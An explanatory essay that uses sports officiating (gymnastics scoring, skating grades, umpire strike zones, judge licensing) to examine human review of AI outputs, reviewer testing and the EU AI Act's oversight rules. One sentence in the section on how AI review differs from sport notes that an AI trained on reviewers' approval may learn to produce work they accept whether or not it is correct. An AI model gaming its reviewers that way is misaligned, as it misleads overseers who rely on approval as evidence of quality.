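# What layered expert adjudication can teach about human oversight of AI decisions

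## How officiating is layered, and where people review AI

Officiating means applying the rules of a contest to what the competitors do. In most organised sports, an officiating body writes the rules, licenses, assigns and disciplines the officials, and divides their work into several layers. One official makes the first call, and others have limited powers to correct it or hear complaints about it. Human oversight of AI is a newer practice with a similar structure. A reviewer checks what an AI system has produced and can approve, change or reject it, and sometimes a supervisor or an appeal process can review that decision. In both settings, fallible people have to decide similar cases the same way, often quickly, while someone with a stake in the result may be trying to influence them. Sports organisations have worked on this problem for decades, mostly in public, and their rulebooks set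 out in detail who may overrule whom.

### The layers in artistic gymnastics

In artistic gymnastics, a mark has two main parts. The difficulty score adds up the value of the elements in the routine, and the execution score starts from 10 and falls with each fault. Penalties, such as the one for stepping over the boundary line, come off the total. In an award on the 2024 Olympics, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) recorded that Sabrina Maneca-Voinea of Romania received 5.900 for difficulty and 7.900 for execution, less a penalty of 0.1, for a total of 13.700.

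Separate judges produce the two parts of the score. The *General Judges' Rules* (2026) of FIG, the sport's international federation, assign two difficulty judges, seven execution judges and one apparatus supervisor to each apparatus at the Olympics. All hold an international licence whose category limits the events and roles open to them. The difficulty judges decide which elements count. The execution judges form a panel in the strict sense, meaning that several judges assess the same performance and a fixed rule combines their marks.

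The apparatus supervisor calculates their own difficulty score, and the scoring system blocks the result if the judges' score differs too much from it. The supervisor cannot change a mark. That power belongs to the president of the superior jury, which directs the competition and has two or three members at the Olympics. Under FIG's *Appendix to the Codes of Points* (2026), the president tells the judges the supervisor's score, and the judges may change theirs. If they decline, the president may overrule them. A blocked score also triggers a video review by the president and one or two supervisors who had no part in the original score.

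Execution marks have far more protection. The president may step in when a mark is impossible, such as a 9.2 for a routine with a fall, which costs a full point and so limits the mark to 9.0. The system also blocks the result when two judges on the same panel differ by more than 2.00 points. Otherwise, marks of 8.8 and 7.8 from two judges "must be accepted without interference".

Appeals about marks follow a separate route from appeals that mainly concern people. A gymnast's federation may ask for a review of the difficulty score but not the execution score, and the president of the superior jury decides the request from official footage. Under FIG's *Technical Regulations 2026* (2026), that decision is final and CAS has no jurisdiction over it. In 2024, when the same limit on execution scores applied, an inquiry on Maneca-Voinea's behalf unsuccessfully sought a difficulty score of 6.100.

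The Jury of Appeal, whose members must not have taken part in the earlier decisions, hears appeals from judges whom the superior jury has warned or excluded and from sanctioned team officials. It also hears delegation heads' complaints about how the event was run. It does not re-score routines. A judge whom the federation punishes after the competition can appeal to the disciplinary commission of the Gymnastics Ethics Foundation and then to CAS, so judges can appeal further than gymnasts can.

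The technical committee sits above all these layers and writes the Code of Points, the book of values and deductions that the judges apply. The federation's executive committee approves the Code, and changes need at least six months' notice before they take effect in competition. The technical committee also decides urgent problems at major events that no rule covers, and it reviews the judges' work on video afterwards. Its president normally chairs the superior jury as well. The layers are therefore less separate than their names suggest, because much the same people write the standard, supervise its use and grade those who used it. Only the Jury of Appeal has to stay separate, and it may not give an opinion on a case that might later come before it.

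### Bias and noise

Judges make two kinds of error, bias and noise, which call for different treatment. Bias is error that consistently goes in one direction, such as giving higher marks to one's own country. It can be unintentional, and FIG punishes biased judging either way. Noise is unwanted variation, between judges or in one judge's own decisions, on cases that deserve the same decision. Suppose a routine deserves exactly 8.0 for execution and two panels of five judges mark it (the figures are invented).

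| Panel | Marks | Average | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2, 8.3, 8.3, 8.3, 8.4 | 8.3 | 0.094 |
| B | 7.6, 7.8, 7.9, 8.3, 8.4 | 8.0 | 0.092 |

Individual judges on the two panels are about equally inaccurate. Their mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance of the marks, is 0.090 + 0.004 for panel A and 0 + 0.092 for panel B. But panel B gives the gymnast a much more accurate score, because its judges' errors cancel (exactly in this example, roughly in practice). Panel A's score is 0.3 too high, and adding fifty more judges with the same bias would not correct it.

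Worse, panel A looks like the better panel to anyone who doesn't know that the routine deserved 8.0, because its five judges closely agree. Having two people mark the same case is enough to reveal noise, but detecting a bias that everyone shares requires an outside estimate of the right answer.

AI systems can share errors in the same way. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight set-ups of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. On 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic but human coders had chosen a different one. Answers were more likely to match the coders' when all eight agreed. The study's reference set-up matched the coders on 69.6% of all questions and on 79.0% of the unanimous ones, but about one in five unanimous answers still differed from the human label.

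### Fact and judgement

Whether a tennis ball landed in is a question of fact that a good enough instrument can settle. But two competent referees can watch the same flawless footage of a tackle and disagree about whether it was reckless, because that is a judgement that depends on how much risk the rules tolerate as well as what happened.

Tabesh (2026), in *The World Cup’s VAR fights are a preview of every company’s AI*, distinguishes seeing clearly from judging what is seen, both in football's video review and in organisations' use of AI. Cameras and sensors reduce mistakes that come from not seeing clearly, but they cannot decide whether the contact they show deserves a penalty. Tabesh argues that the subjectivity moves elsewhere, as people who used to argue about what the referee saw now argue about when video officials should intervene. The essay is a decision-making researcher's argument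 rather than a measurement, but the rules of gymnastics divide the work similarly. At world championships and the Olympics, FIG provides for a scoring assistance system that supplies data on body position and movement, with the stated purpose of supporting the difficulty score. Difficulty is also the part of the score that a federation may contest. The seven judges still score execution, which depends more on judgement.

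Questions of fact and questions of judgement need different remedies. A question of fact needs a better instrument, and whoever has it can replace the first answer. A question of judgement needs a clearer written standard, training so that judges interpret it the same way, and usually more than one judge. Senior officials should also show some restraint in overruling junior ones on questions of judgement, since their opinion may be no better. Many decisions involve both kinds of question. An insurance claim for a burst pipe may depend on whether the policy was in force that day, which a reviewer can look up in a database, and on whether the owner had neglected the pipe, which requires judgement.

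### Three places where people judge AI outputs

People judge what AI systems produce at three points in a system's life, and a mistake travels a different distance from each.

During training, people rate answers. In a common method, a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers raters prefer, then adjusts the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer long or confident answers, that preference can affect everything the finished system writes, and no customers are present during training to object.

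Before release, testers assess the model as a whole. They set it tasks, including requests it should refuse, grade its responses, and give the developer evidence for deciding whether to release, restrict or withhold it. That decision matters most at this stage, and a test that the testers didn't think to run can matter more than a wrong grade.

Once the system is in use, reviewers approve individual decisions, such as a loan, a diagnosis or a benefit payment. This is the kind of AI review most like a referee's call. A mistake usually affects one person, who may notice it and complain.

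### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the makers and users of systems that it classes as high-risk, including many in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Article 14 covers human oversight. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be in a position to:

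- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, so as to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

For biometric identification, the last part of *Article 14* also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

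These conditions make oversight possible, but they don't specify how many errors an overseer should catch, and a person could meet all of them and still keep approving bad decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats the definition of "effective" oversight as an open problem, along with how well an overseer must understand a system's limits. Officiating bodies have had to put numbers on comparable questions to decide which judges to send to the Olympics.

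Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to its recitals, compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the text. For the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Another firm, DLA Piper, gives 2 August 2028 for AI that is, or is part of, a product already covered by EU product legislation.

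### A hypothetical insurer, and how its task differs from sport

In a hypothetical example, an insurer's AI drafts 10,000 claim decisions a week, 4% of which are wrong, and staff review the drafts before they go out. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves open whether the law would class the system as high-risk.

Each week, then, 400 drafts are wrong and 9,600 are right. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 96% of the time, so the insurer can learn almost nothing from a high rate of correct approvals about whether anyone is checking. The work is also more monotonous than judging a final. Someone who reads 50 drafts a day will see two wrong ones on average. If the errors fall at random, they will see none on about one day in eight (0.96^50 ≈ 0.13).

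Volume is the plainest difference from sport. An Olympic apparatus has at least ten officials for one routine at a time, while the insurer has a few minutes of one person's attention for each draft. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where the number of items (V) times the time each one needs (L) must not exceed the reviewers' available time (C). At six minutes a draft, the insurer needs 1,000 hours of reading a week. With fewer hours, reviewers must leave some drafts unread or read all of them less thoroughly.

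Naito also shows that if load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, load eventually exceeds capacity. If capacity is otherwise flat and load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays that point by 2.6 years. This argument concerns fields where anyone may submit, such as patent applications. The inequality also applies to an insurer, but its load depends on its customers' claims and won't necessarily grow this way unless claimants start using AI to file more.

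An organisation short of time will send only some outputs to a person, and it can easily choose the wrong ones. When Yorke applied one confidence threshold to the eight set-ups, the share flagged for human review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, which would be 90 to 4,100 of every 10,000 drafts.

AI review also often lacks an agreed right answer. A gymnastics supervisor can use the Code of Points to set a control score, the best available estimate of the correct mark, and compare the judges' scores with it. A summary or a piece of advice may have no comparable standard, and raters who disagree may both have good reasons. Even Yorke's comparison uses human coders' labels as the reference, and when the model and a coder disagree, the mismatch alone does not show which was wrong.

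Finally, an AI system may have been trained on reviewers' approval. Gymnasts also prepare with the judges in mind, but they still have to perform the routine. The AI system may have learned to produce work that reviewers accept whether or not it is correct, which makes their approval weaker evidence that the work is good.

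## Choosing and licensing reviewers

An organisation that wants people to check an AI system's work must first decide who is good enough to do it. FIG decides by examination. Almost every judge at an international gymnastics competition needs a licence, called a brevet, and has to earn it again in each Olympic cycle.

### How gymnastics licenses its judges

A candidate for the 2025–2028 licence must be at least 18, have a working knowledge of English and be a citizen of the country whose federation registers them. Candidates who received a sanction more serious than a warning in the previous cycle are ineligible. Candidates prepare online with lecture slides, practice routines and competition videos, then take a practical examination but no theory paper.

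The examination differs between disciplines. Under FIG's *Specific Rules for Men's Artistic Gymnastics* (2022), which covered the previous cycle, candidates marked the execution of 30 routines, with at most 30 seconds for each. A program compared their deductions with those of experts. An error of 0.3 earned 65% if the experts had deducted 0.4 or less, but 100% if they had deducted more than 2.5, because exact agreement is harder on a routine with many faults. The pass mark was an average of 70%. In the difficulty test, each wrong element value lowered the mark for that routine by 12.5 percentage points, and the pass mark was 60%. A candidate who got three element values wrong in every routine but made no other errors would therefore have passed with 62.5%.

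Scoring a list of answers is harder. If a candidate misses one element, every later answer is one place too early and looks wrong. The program in FIG's *Specific Rules for Rhythmic Gymnastics* (July 2024 draft) therefore tries different alignments of the candidate's list with the experts' and keeps the one with the smallest total error. In FIG's worked example, this cuts the error from 3.1 to 0.7. A test that asks AI reviewers to list the faults in a long document would need a similar method.

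Candidates are identified by number during the examination. In aerobic gymnastics, the numbers are drawn beforehand and no paper carries a name or country, according to FIG's *Specific Rules for Aerobic Gymnastics* (2024). In every discipline, the technical committee sets the boundaries between excellent, very good, good, pass and fail after seeing the numbered results of the first course, held in Lausanne in late 2024. FIG publishes that scale and applies it to all later courses in the cycle. The committee can see how hard the test was before it fixes the boundaries, but it cannot lower them later for a weak group. Later courses use different routines, so the same boundary represents the same standard only if those routines are equally hard to judge.

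The grades and the judge's earlier experience together determine one of four categories. For artistic gymnastics, the main rules are:

| Category | Grades needed (difficulty, execution) | International competitions judged in the previous cycle | May judge difficulty at | May judge execution at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent, very good | Four, including a senior or junior World Championships | Any event | Any event |
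| 2 | Very good, very good | Three, two of them above the lowest group of events | Any event except the Olympics | Any event |
| 3 | Good, good | Two, or none with Category 2 grades | Lowest group of events | Any event except the Olympics |
| 4 | Pass, pass | None | No event | Lowest group of events |

New judges, however able, cannot rise above Category 3 in their first cycle. Judges who have the grades for a category but not the experience are placed in a lower one and have until the end of 2026 to gain the missing experience. Category 1 is an exception, because it is available only at the first course. Each judge may retake the examination once per cycle, and the second result stands.

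The limits depend on the role as well as the event. At the Olympics, a Category 2 judge may mark execution but not difficulty. One likely reason is that seven judges mark execution, while only two decide the difficulty score.

Old licences expired when a judge's new result came out, or on 1 April 2025 at the latest. A judge who misses one cycle can regain their former category by passing the examination and making up any missing experience. After a longer gap, they start again as a national judge. Because FIG revises the Code of Points every cycle, the expiry ties each licence to the version of the rules the judge was tested on.

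Members of the technical committee keep their category without an examination, and new members only have to study the materials and attend the first course. They may also serve on the Olympic superior jury whatever their category. So the people who write the standard and supervise its use do not have to show that they can still apply it. Their seniority is weak evidence that they can, because FIG's hand-picked reference judges were no more accurate than ordinary panel members in data from 2013–2016.

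### Rules on conflicts of interest

The examination tests whether judges can mark accurately, and other rules address conflicts of interest. A judge may not mark a close relative, or a pair or group that includes one. FIG defines close relatives broadly enough to include grandparents, cousins, spouses, former spouses and partners who live with the gymnast.

As written, this rule doesn't stop a judge from marking the relative's rivals, and a judge can help one gymnast by marking down another. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) cites a study of the 1984 Olympics which found that judges favoured gymnasts from their own country and penalised close competitors from elsewhere. FIG's disclosure rule may cover such cases. It requires any potential conflict to be reported to the president of the technical committee or the superior jury, and at major events also to the secretary general,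 so that they can act.

Presidents, chief executives and secretaries general of national federations may not officiate at FIG events. FIG's own office-holders may not officiate either, except for technical committee members, who normally serve only as supervisors or technical delegates.

Judges still represent the same national federations that send the gymnasts, which is the scheme's largest conflict of interest. FIG limits its effect by restricting who can sit on a panel. Judges on an aerobic or rhythmic panel must come from different federations, and the 2022 men's rules required neutral execution judges in team and apparatus finals.

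### Tennis badges

Tennis relies less on examinations for its top badges. *World Tennis Frequently Asked Questions*, from the International Tennis Federation (ITF), describes schools for national officials and for green, white and higher badges. A chair umpire earns a bronze badge, the lowest international one, by passing a school. A panel from the ITF, the men's and women's tours and the Grand Slam tournaments decides promotions to silver and gold at a yearly recertification meeting, according to Tennis New Zealand's page *Chair Umpire*.

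As in gymnastics, a tennis official's badge level limits which jobs they can do. Under the ITF's *2026 WTT Minimum Officiating Requirements*, a designated chair umpire who takes on certain other duties at a tournament must be replaced in the chair by someone with the same badge or a higher one.

The tennis panel can consider how an umpire handles an angry player or a long match, which a video test would miss. But outsiders can check a panel's judgment less easily than a published pass mark, and an umpire who is passed over has less evidence to contest the decision. In July 2026, the international skating federation concentrated this kind of power by appointing one head of officials for figure skating and one for speed skating, to lead training, evaluation and appointments (ISU, 2026). This should make standards more consistent, but it also gives each head's idea of good judging more influence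 over who gets to judge.

### Whether licences and experience predict accuracy

Judges with higher licences seem to be more accurate. In *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 23 aerobic gymnastics judges with FIG licences and 26 with a Chinese national qualification. Each judge scored 60 three-second clips twice, once for difficulty and once for execution. The FIG judges were more accurate by 10.0 percentage points on difficulty (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 16.1) and 8.1 points on execution (2.3 to 14.0). Both groups took about the same time to answer.

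The licence may not explain the gap. On average, the FIG judges had officiated for 14.5 years, compared with 2.0 for the other judges, and were 14 years older. International judges also set the correct answers, so some of the FIG judges' advantage may come from habits they share with those judges. Of the 24 FIG judges originally recruited, one held Category 1, ten held Category 3 and 13 held Category 4, so the study cannot show whether FIG's four categories separate better judges from worse ones.

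Mercier and Heiniger analysed marks from 21 international and continental competitions, mostly given by Category 1 judges, and found significant differences in accuracy between judges. This suggests that even the top category is only a rough guide to a judge's accuracy. They argue that following judges over thousands of real marks is much more precise than a 30-routine examination, and FIG has used such records to choose judges for major events.

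Years of experience are a less reliable guide. Pizzera and Raab surveyed 370 officials in football, handball, ice hockey and trampoline and related their backgrounds to measures of their performance. *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015) reports that officiating experience was the best predictor of performance in handball, ice hockey and trampoline. In football the relation was not linear, and referees needed at least ten years of experience before it helped. These are correlations, and experienced officials may perform better simply because sports drop weaker ones early.

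In baseball, by contrast, the most accurate umpires had far less experience than the least accurate. Researchers at Boston University compared umpires' ball and strike calls from 2008 to 2018 with pitch-tracking data. The ten most accurate umpires averaged 2.7 years of experience, and the ten least accurate averaged 20.6. Boston University's *POV* column on the 2021 season gave averages of 5 and 22 years, and noted that seniority still counted in choosing crew chiefs.

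Comparing the two extremes leaves out most umpires. *On the Association of Umpire Performance with Age and Experience in MLB* notes that age and experience are highly correlated, which complicates any analysis. Worse eyesight or slower reactions with age could therefore hide a real benefit from practice. But an employer who promoted umpires by length of service would still have chosen many of the least accurate ones.

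People may make some judgements better if they have done the activity themselves. Pizzera describes an experiment in which basketball players predicted the outcome of free throws earlier and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists, who had watched a lot of basketball. Predicting a shot differs from refereeing, though, and in Pizzera and Raab's survey the value of playing experience varied by sport. This is a reason to try former claims handlers or practising doctors as reviewers of AI decisions, but they should still take the test.

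### What a licence for AI reviewers would contain

Developers already screen some of the people who rate answers during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants ranked answers to the same request, and OpenAI checked how often they agreed with its own researchers. A second group, hired through the same suppliers without the screening, agreed with one another about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. The groups differed in other ways, but these figures are no evidence that the screening made raters more consistent.

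To license its reviewers, the hypothetical insurer would first test them on real drafts. The test would need more wrong drafts than an ordinary sample contains, because a candidate could pass on an ordinary sample by approving everything. The insurer could use 30 wrong drafts and 30 right ones and mark the two groups separately, so that a candidate who approved everything or rejected everything would fail.

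Thirty wrong drafts is still few enough for a weak reviewer to pass by luck. If candidates must catch 21 of them, someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run will pass this part about 94% of the time. Someone who catches only 60% will pass about 18% of the time, or 32% if allowed two attempts. With 120 wrong drafts and the same 70% pass mark, the weaker reviewer's chance on one attempt falls to about 2%. But that test would have 240 drafts in all, which at six minutes each would take each candidate 24 hours instead of six.

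The decisions a reviewer is allowed to make should depend on the subject and the stakes. A reviewer might qualify for claims about burst pipes and stolen bicycles but need a separate test for injury claims, and more experience before approving the refusal of a large claim on their own. Pass marks would also need adjusting, since some subjects are harder to judge. Mercier and Heiniger found that gymnastics judges were less accurate on the pommel horse than on the vault, and the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) thought it highly unlikely that the pommel horse judges were less competent.

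A fixed four-year expiry would suit the insurer badly. A new model may make different mistakes, and a change to the rubric (the written criteria for a good decision) may make a previously right answer wrong. Either change should trigger a new test, at least on the kinds of claim affected. If the insurer had 30 reviewers, repeating the six-hour test would take 180 hours, nearly a fifth of the 1,000 hours of reading it needs each week. After minor changes, a shorter test combined with records of reviewers' everyday accuracy would be more practical.

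The conflict-of-interest rules could follow FIG's but should close the gap in those rules about rivals. A reviewer should not handle a claim by a cousin or by the driver who hit the cousin's car. No one whose bonus depends on launching the AI system, or on the number of drafts approved, should decide whether the system's output is good enough. Managers who review drafts should take the same test as everyone else.

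### The cost of a smaller pool

Strict entry rules leave fewer people to choose from, which can eventually lower quality. Mercier and Heiniger found that women judges in artistic gymnastics marked about 15% more accurately than men. Women judges have fewer apparatus to learn and receive more training, but there was still a smaller gap in trampoline, where men and women have the same training and tasks. The researchers suspect an important reason is that more women take part in the sport, so there are more potential women judges to choose from.

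Licensing does not have to reduce the number of reviewers. More than 900 judges passed the men's artistic licence course in 2025, the most ever, according to FIG, although that figure excludes those who let their licences lapse. In Asian tennis, officials need 85% at a national or regional school to advance, and those who score less stay at the entry level. ATF (2025), the regional federation, added two tiers below the international badges partly to increase the number of national officials. An insurer could likewise let people who narrowly miss the pass mark review simple claims under supervision. It also needs a rule for weeks when it is short of qualified reviewers. When qualified judges are short, FIG lets the person in charge of a competition take "any measures necessary", which for an insurer could mean giving difficult claims to unqualified staff when a delay would do less harm.

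Uniformity among reviewers is harder to notice than a shortage of them. Nearly all international gymnastics judges are former gymnasts, and the examination rewards agreement with experts. An AI developer that selects raters by their agreement with its researchers may likewise end up with people who share the researchers' blind spots, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Test material can add to the problem, as when Yin and colleagues kept only clips on which all three of their experts agreed. This gives an unambiguous answer key but leaves out the disputed cases where a different background might help most.

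The draft rhythmic gymnastics rules cap Category 1 at two judges per federation, not counting technical committee members, even if a third scores higher than someone from another country who is admitted. An insurer could similarly require every reviewer to meet a minimum standard, then select people with a mix of professional backgrounds from those who pass. Its reviewers would be slightly less accurate as measured, but less likely to all miss the same error.

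## Writing the standard and training reviewers to apply it alike

Someone has to decide what counts as a good performance before judges can take a licensing examination, because the examination needs an answer key. If you ask knowledgeable people how good a jump was, they will disagree, partly because some are thinking of its height and others of its landing. Figure skating tries to reduce this disagreement by splitting the question into smaller ones and giving them to different officials.

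### How skating grades one element

The ISU, the sport's international federation, describes a system in which a technical panel of three people first identifies what the skater did, such as the type of jump or the difficulty level of a spin. The panel can use slow-motion replay and settles disagreements by majority. Each identified element has a published base value. Up to nine judges then grade how well the skater performed it, from –5 to +5.

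ISU's *Communication No. 2788* (2026) tells judges how to reach that grade. For each kind of element it lists six merits. For a solo jump they are:

1. very good height and length;
2. good take-off and landing;
3. effortlessness throughout;
4. steps before the jump, or an unexpected or creative entry or exit;
5. very good body position from take-off to landing;
6. a match with the music.

Each merit adds one to the starting grade, up to +5, but a +4 or +5 requires the first two merits. The judge then subtracts points for errors, using a second list.

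Suppose a skater lands a triple jump exactly a quarter-turn short. The technical panel marks the error, and the jump keeps its full base value. A judge cannot credit a good take-off and landing, so the grade starts at +3 at most, whatever the jump's other merits. The judge then deducts 2 for the error, which leaves at most +1. ISU's *Handbook For Referees and Judges* (2025) gives the same result under the previous season's rules.

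A computer then turns the judges' grades into points. At the 2026 Olympics, Riku Miura and Ryuichi Kihara of Japan performed a triple twist, in which Kihara throws Miura, she rotates three times and he catches her. ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) records a base value of 5.70, six grades of +4 and three of +3. The computer drops one of the highest grades and one of the lowest, then averages the rest to get 3.71. Each point of that average is worth 10% of the base value, so the pair gained 2.12 points for execution and 7.82 in total.

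Splitting up the judgement helps only if judges grade the parts separately. Skating judges also mark the whole programme for composition, presentation and skating skills, and the handbook warns referees about judges whose three marks always move together. In its example, a judge gives one skater 5.50, 5.25 and 5.00, the next 6.00, 5.75 and 5.50, and a third 4.50, 4.25 and 4.00. That judge has recorded a single overall impression as three marks. An organisation that grades AI answers for accuracy, completeness and tone can check its own graders for the same pattern.

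### What changed for 2026–27

The new guidelines narrowed judges' discretion for some errors and widened it for others, although *ISU Tightens GOE rules and Refines Judging Criteria for 2026–27 Season* (Slater, 2026, in *Golden Skate*) described them as a general narrowing. The table compares the best grade a judge could give in each season.

| Error | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | –3 | –3 |
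| Poor take-off | +1 | 0 |
| Two three-turns (turns on one foot) between jumps | +1 | –1 |
| Spin that drifts slightly off centre | +2 | +3 |

Poor take-offs and double three-turns now limit the starting grade to +2. The same limit on falls, step-outs and take-offs from the wrong edge already appears in U.S. Figure Skating's *Changes and clarifications for GOE and Program Components for season 2025/26*, although Slater presents it as new. The general limit for an element with any error rose from +3 to +4. A grade of +4 or +5 used to require the first three merits (U.S. Figure Skating, 2025) and now requires two.

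Other merits can offset a deduction but not a limit on the starting grade. A judge who sees a fall can choose only –3, –4 or –5, however high the jump was. The hypothetical insurer could set a similar limit for its claim letters. The reviewer should have to fail any draft that refuses a valid claim, even if the letter is clear and courteous and quotes the right clause.

### Baseball's three strike zones

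Baseball has had three standards for calling balls and strikes at the same time, even though its rule looks easier to apply because it concerns geometry. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind the plate calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone and a ball otherwise.

The first is the written rule, which defines the strike zone as a solid shape above home plate, running from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of that space.

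The strike zone that umpires customarily call is a second standard alongside the rulebook's. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026. Umpires' zone was widest when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and tightest with no balls and two strikes. Before 2026, batters with several All-Star selections also tended to get a smaller zone than other batters, which helped them. The rulebook contains none of these variations, but it made the umpire's judgement final, so the customary zone had some official standing.

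Major League Baseball (MLB) added a third standard with its automated system. The automated zone is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The league began trials in 2019 and took seven years to settle on a design. Early versions followed the three-dimensional rulebook zone more closely, but players found some of the calls unfamiliar. The league then adjusted the automated zone towards what umpires already called.

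In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) trace those choices to technical feasibility, economic interest, the integrity and stability of the game, and gamesmanship. They interviewed seven league executives and eleven fans, and observed games and umpire training camps. This is good evidence of how the league reasoned, but less so of what players and working umpires think. They also noticed that fans praised the system for making "correct" calls even though its zone differed from the rulebook's.

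Korea's professional league defines its automated strike zone differently from MLB. According to *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026), the Korean zone is 47.18 cm wide, 4 cm wider than MLB's, and since 2025 its top has been at 55.75% of the batter's height. For a batter 183 cm tall, that is about 4 cm higher than in MLB. The Korean system also checks a pitch's height at both the middle and the back of the plate. Both systems apply their definitions precisely, but they would still call some pitches differently.

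Wang and colleagues argue that such a system is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation to it. Umpire Scorecards takes the same view in *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) and now grades umpires against the automated zone. It previously penalised only near-certain errors. The site estimates that dropping this tolerance adds 1.5 errors per 100 pitches, and that applying the new zone to past calls lowers accuracy by about another half a percentage point. Umpires could therefore appear to get worse even if they made the same calls as before.

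An insurer may have three standards too. Its policy might require customers to report damage "promptly", while experienced staff accept anything within 30 days and an automated check flags reports after 14. A reviewer who approves a claim reported on day 20 would be right by the staff's standard but wrong by the automated check's. The insurer needs to decide which standard governs before it tests anyone, and it should keep the old standard so it can compare accuracy over time.

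### Calibration by feedback

A written standard doesn't ensure that people apply it alike, so MLB also grades its umpires. After games, it compares their calls with tracking data and gives them the results. The league doesn't count a wrong call against the umpire if the pitch was very close to the edge of the strike zone. Under a labour agreement that took effect in 2025, it cut this tolerance from two inches to three-quarters of an inch. An umpire who habitually called strikes an inch and a half outside the zone would now be marked down for calls the league used to excuse.

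FanSided (2026) reports that strikes called just outside the zone fell from 2.1% of all pitches in 2024 to 1.6% in 2025. They fell to 1.5% in the first third of 2026, when teams could first challenge calls in regular-season games, so most of the fall came before then. The site attributes the fall to umpires anticipating the challenge system and does not mention the new grading. Both explanations fit the timing, because the league tried out challenges in spring training in 2025, the same year it narrowed the tolerance. The small further fall in 2026 is hard to interpret because the published pitch locations moved that year from the front of the plate to its middle.

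Lee and colleagues corrected for that move. For each edge of the zone, they estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, which measures bias, and how sharply they switched, which measures noise. In 2026 the boundary moved inwards by more than the 2015–2025 trend predicted, but its sharpness stayed on trend. Among fastballs of the most common type within three inches of the edge, umpires called strikes on 41.9% of those outside the zone in 2015–2025 and on 25.0% in 2026. The share of those inside the zone that they called balls barely changed, from 15.3% to 15.4%, but for changeups, a slower pitch, it rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

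This comparison can't isolate the effect of challenges either. The forecast for 2026 extends a straight line fitted to eleven equally weighted seasons, so a sudden change in 2025 would have shifted it by only about 36% of that change. The other 64% would look like a new change in 2026, even if umpires had changed nothing that year. Stricter grading probably helped move the boundary, but the data don't show how much of the movement it caused.

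Occasional corrections may not last. After the automated system overturned a call, umpires adjusted their calls at that edge of the zone for the rest of the game, but Lee and colleagues could not detect the adjustment at the start of the next game. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. Still, the result is a reason to give reviewers regular feedback, including on seeded items, instead of relying on occasional complaints. The feedback should also show whether reviewers are too strict or too lenient, because a reviewer who hears only that they were 90% accurate doesn't know which way to adjust.

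The grades that trainees are measured against also matter. New Zealand's skating association (NZIFSA) compares a trainee judge's grades with the average of all the judges' grades, under its *Probationary Assessment Report Guidelines* (2025). This takes little effort and will expose a trainee who grades unusually, but trainees also learn any bias that the panel shares.

### Errors that depend on the order of cases

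Even a well-trained judge may treat the same case differently depending on when it comes up. Football referees show fewer yellow cards early in a match than a constant rate would predict. Unkelbach and Memmert (2008), in *Game management, context effects, and calibration*, had referees judge the same filmed fouls either in the context of a match or in random order. Those who saw them in context gave fewer yellow cards.

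Their explanation is that referees don't yet know at the start of a match how bad the fouls will get, so they save the severe penalties for later. A second experiment suggested that referees also hold back deliberately to manage the game. If judges marking a series of performances avoid extremes in the same way, they will mark an excellent early performance too low and a terrible one too high.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that decisions also lean against the one before. They studied three groups:

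- US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous case.
- Loan officers in an experiment in India were up to 8 points less likely to approve an application after approving one, when their pay did not depend on accuracy.
- Baseball umpires were about 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one, for pitches in the same place. The effect more than doubled near the edge of the zone.

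The loan officers saw applications in random order, so a real pattern in the applicants' merits cannot easily explain the result. The researchers' preferred explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes a different one due. They could not rule out that a case looks worse after a good one.

The two effects need different remedies. For the first, reviewers can start each session with a few examples ranging from very bad to very good, to learn the range before marking real cases, and recheck their first few marks at the end. For the second, it should help to separate similar cases and reward accuracy, because the effect was stronger when consecutive cases were alike and weaker when loan officers had more to gain from being right. Giving each reviewer the cases in a different random order keeps the errors from affecting the same cases every time, though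 it doesn't remove them.

The leaning effect was also stronger among people whose approval rates were closer to 50%. It may therefore matter less for the insurer's reviewers, who should approve about 96% of drafts, than for raters who choose between two AI answers and pick each side about half the time.

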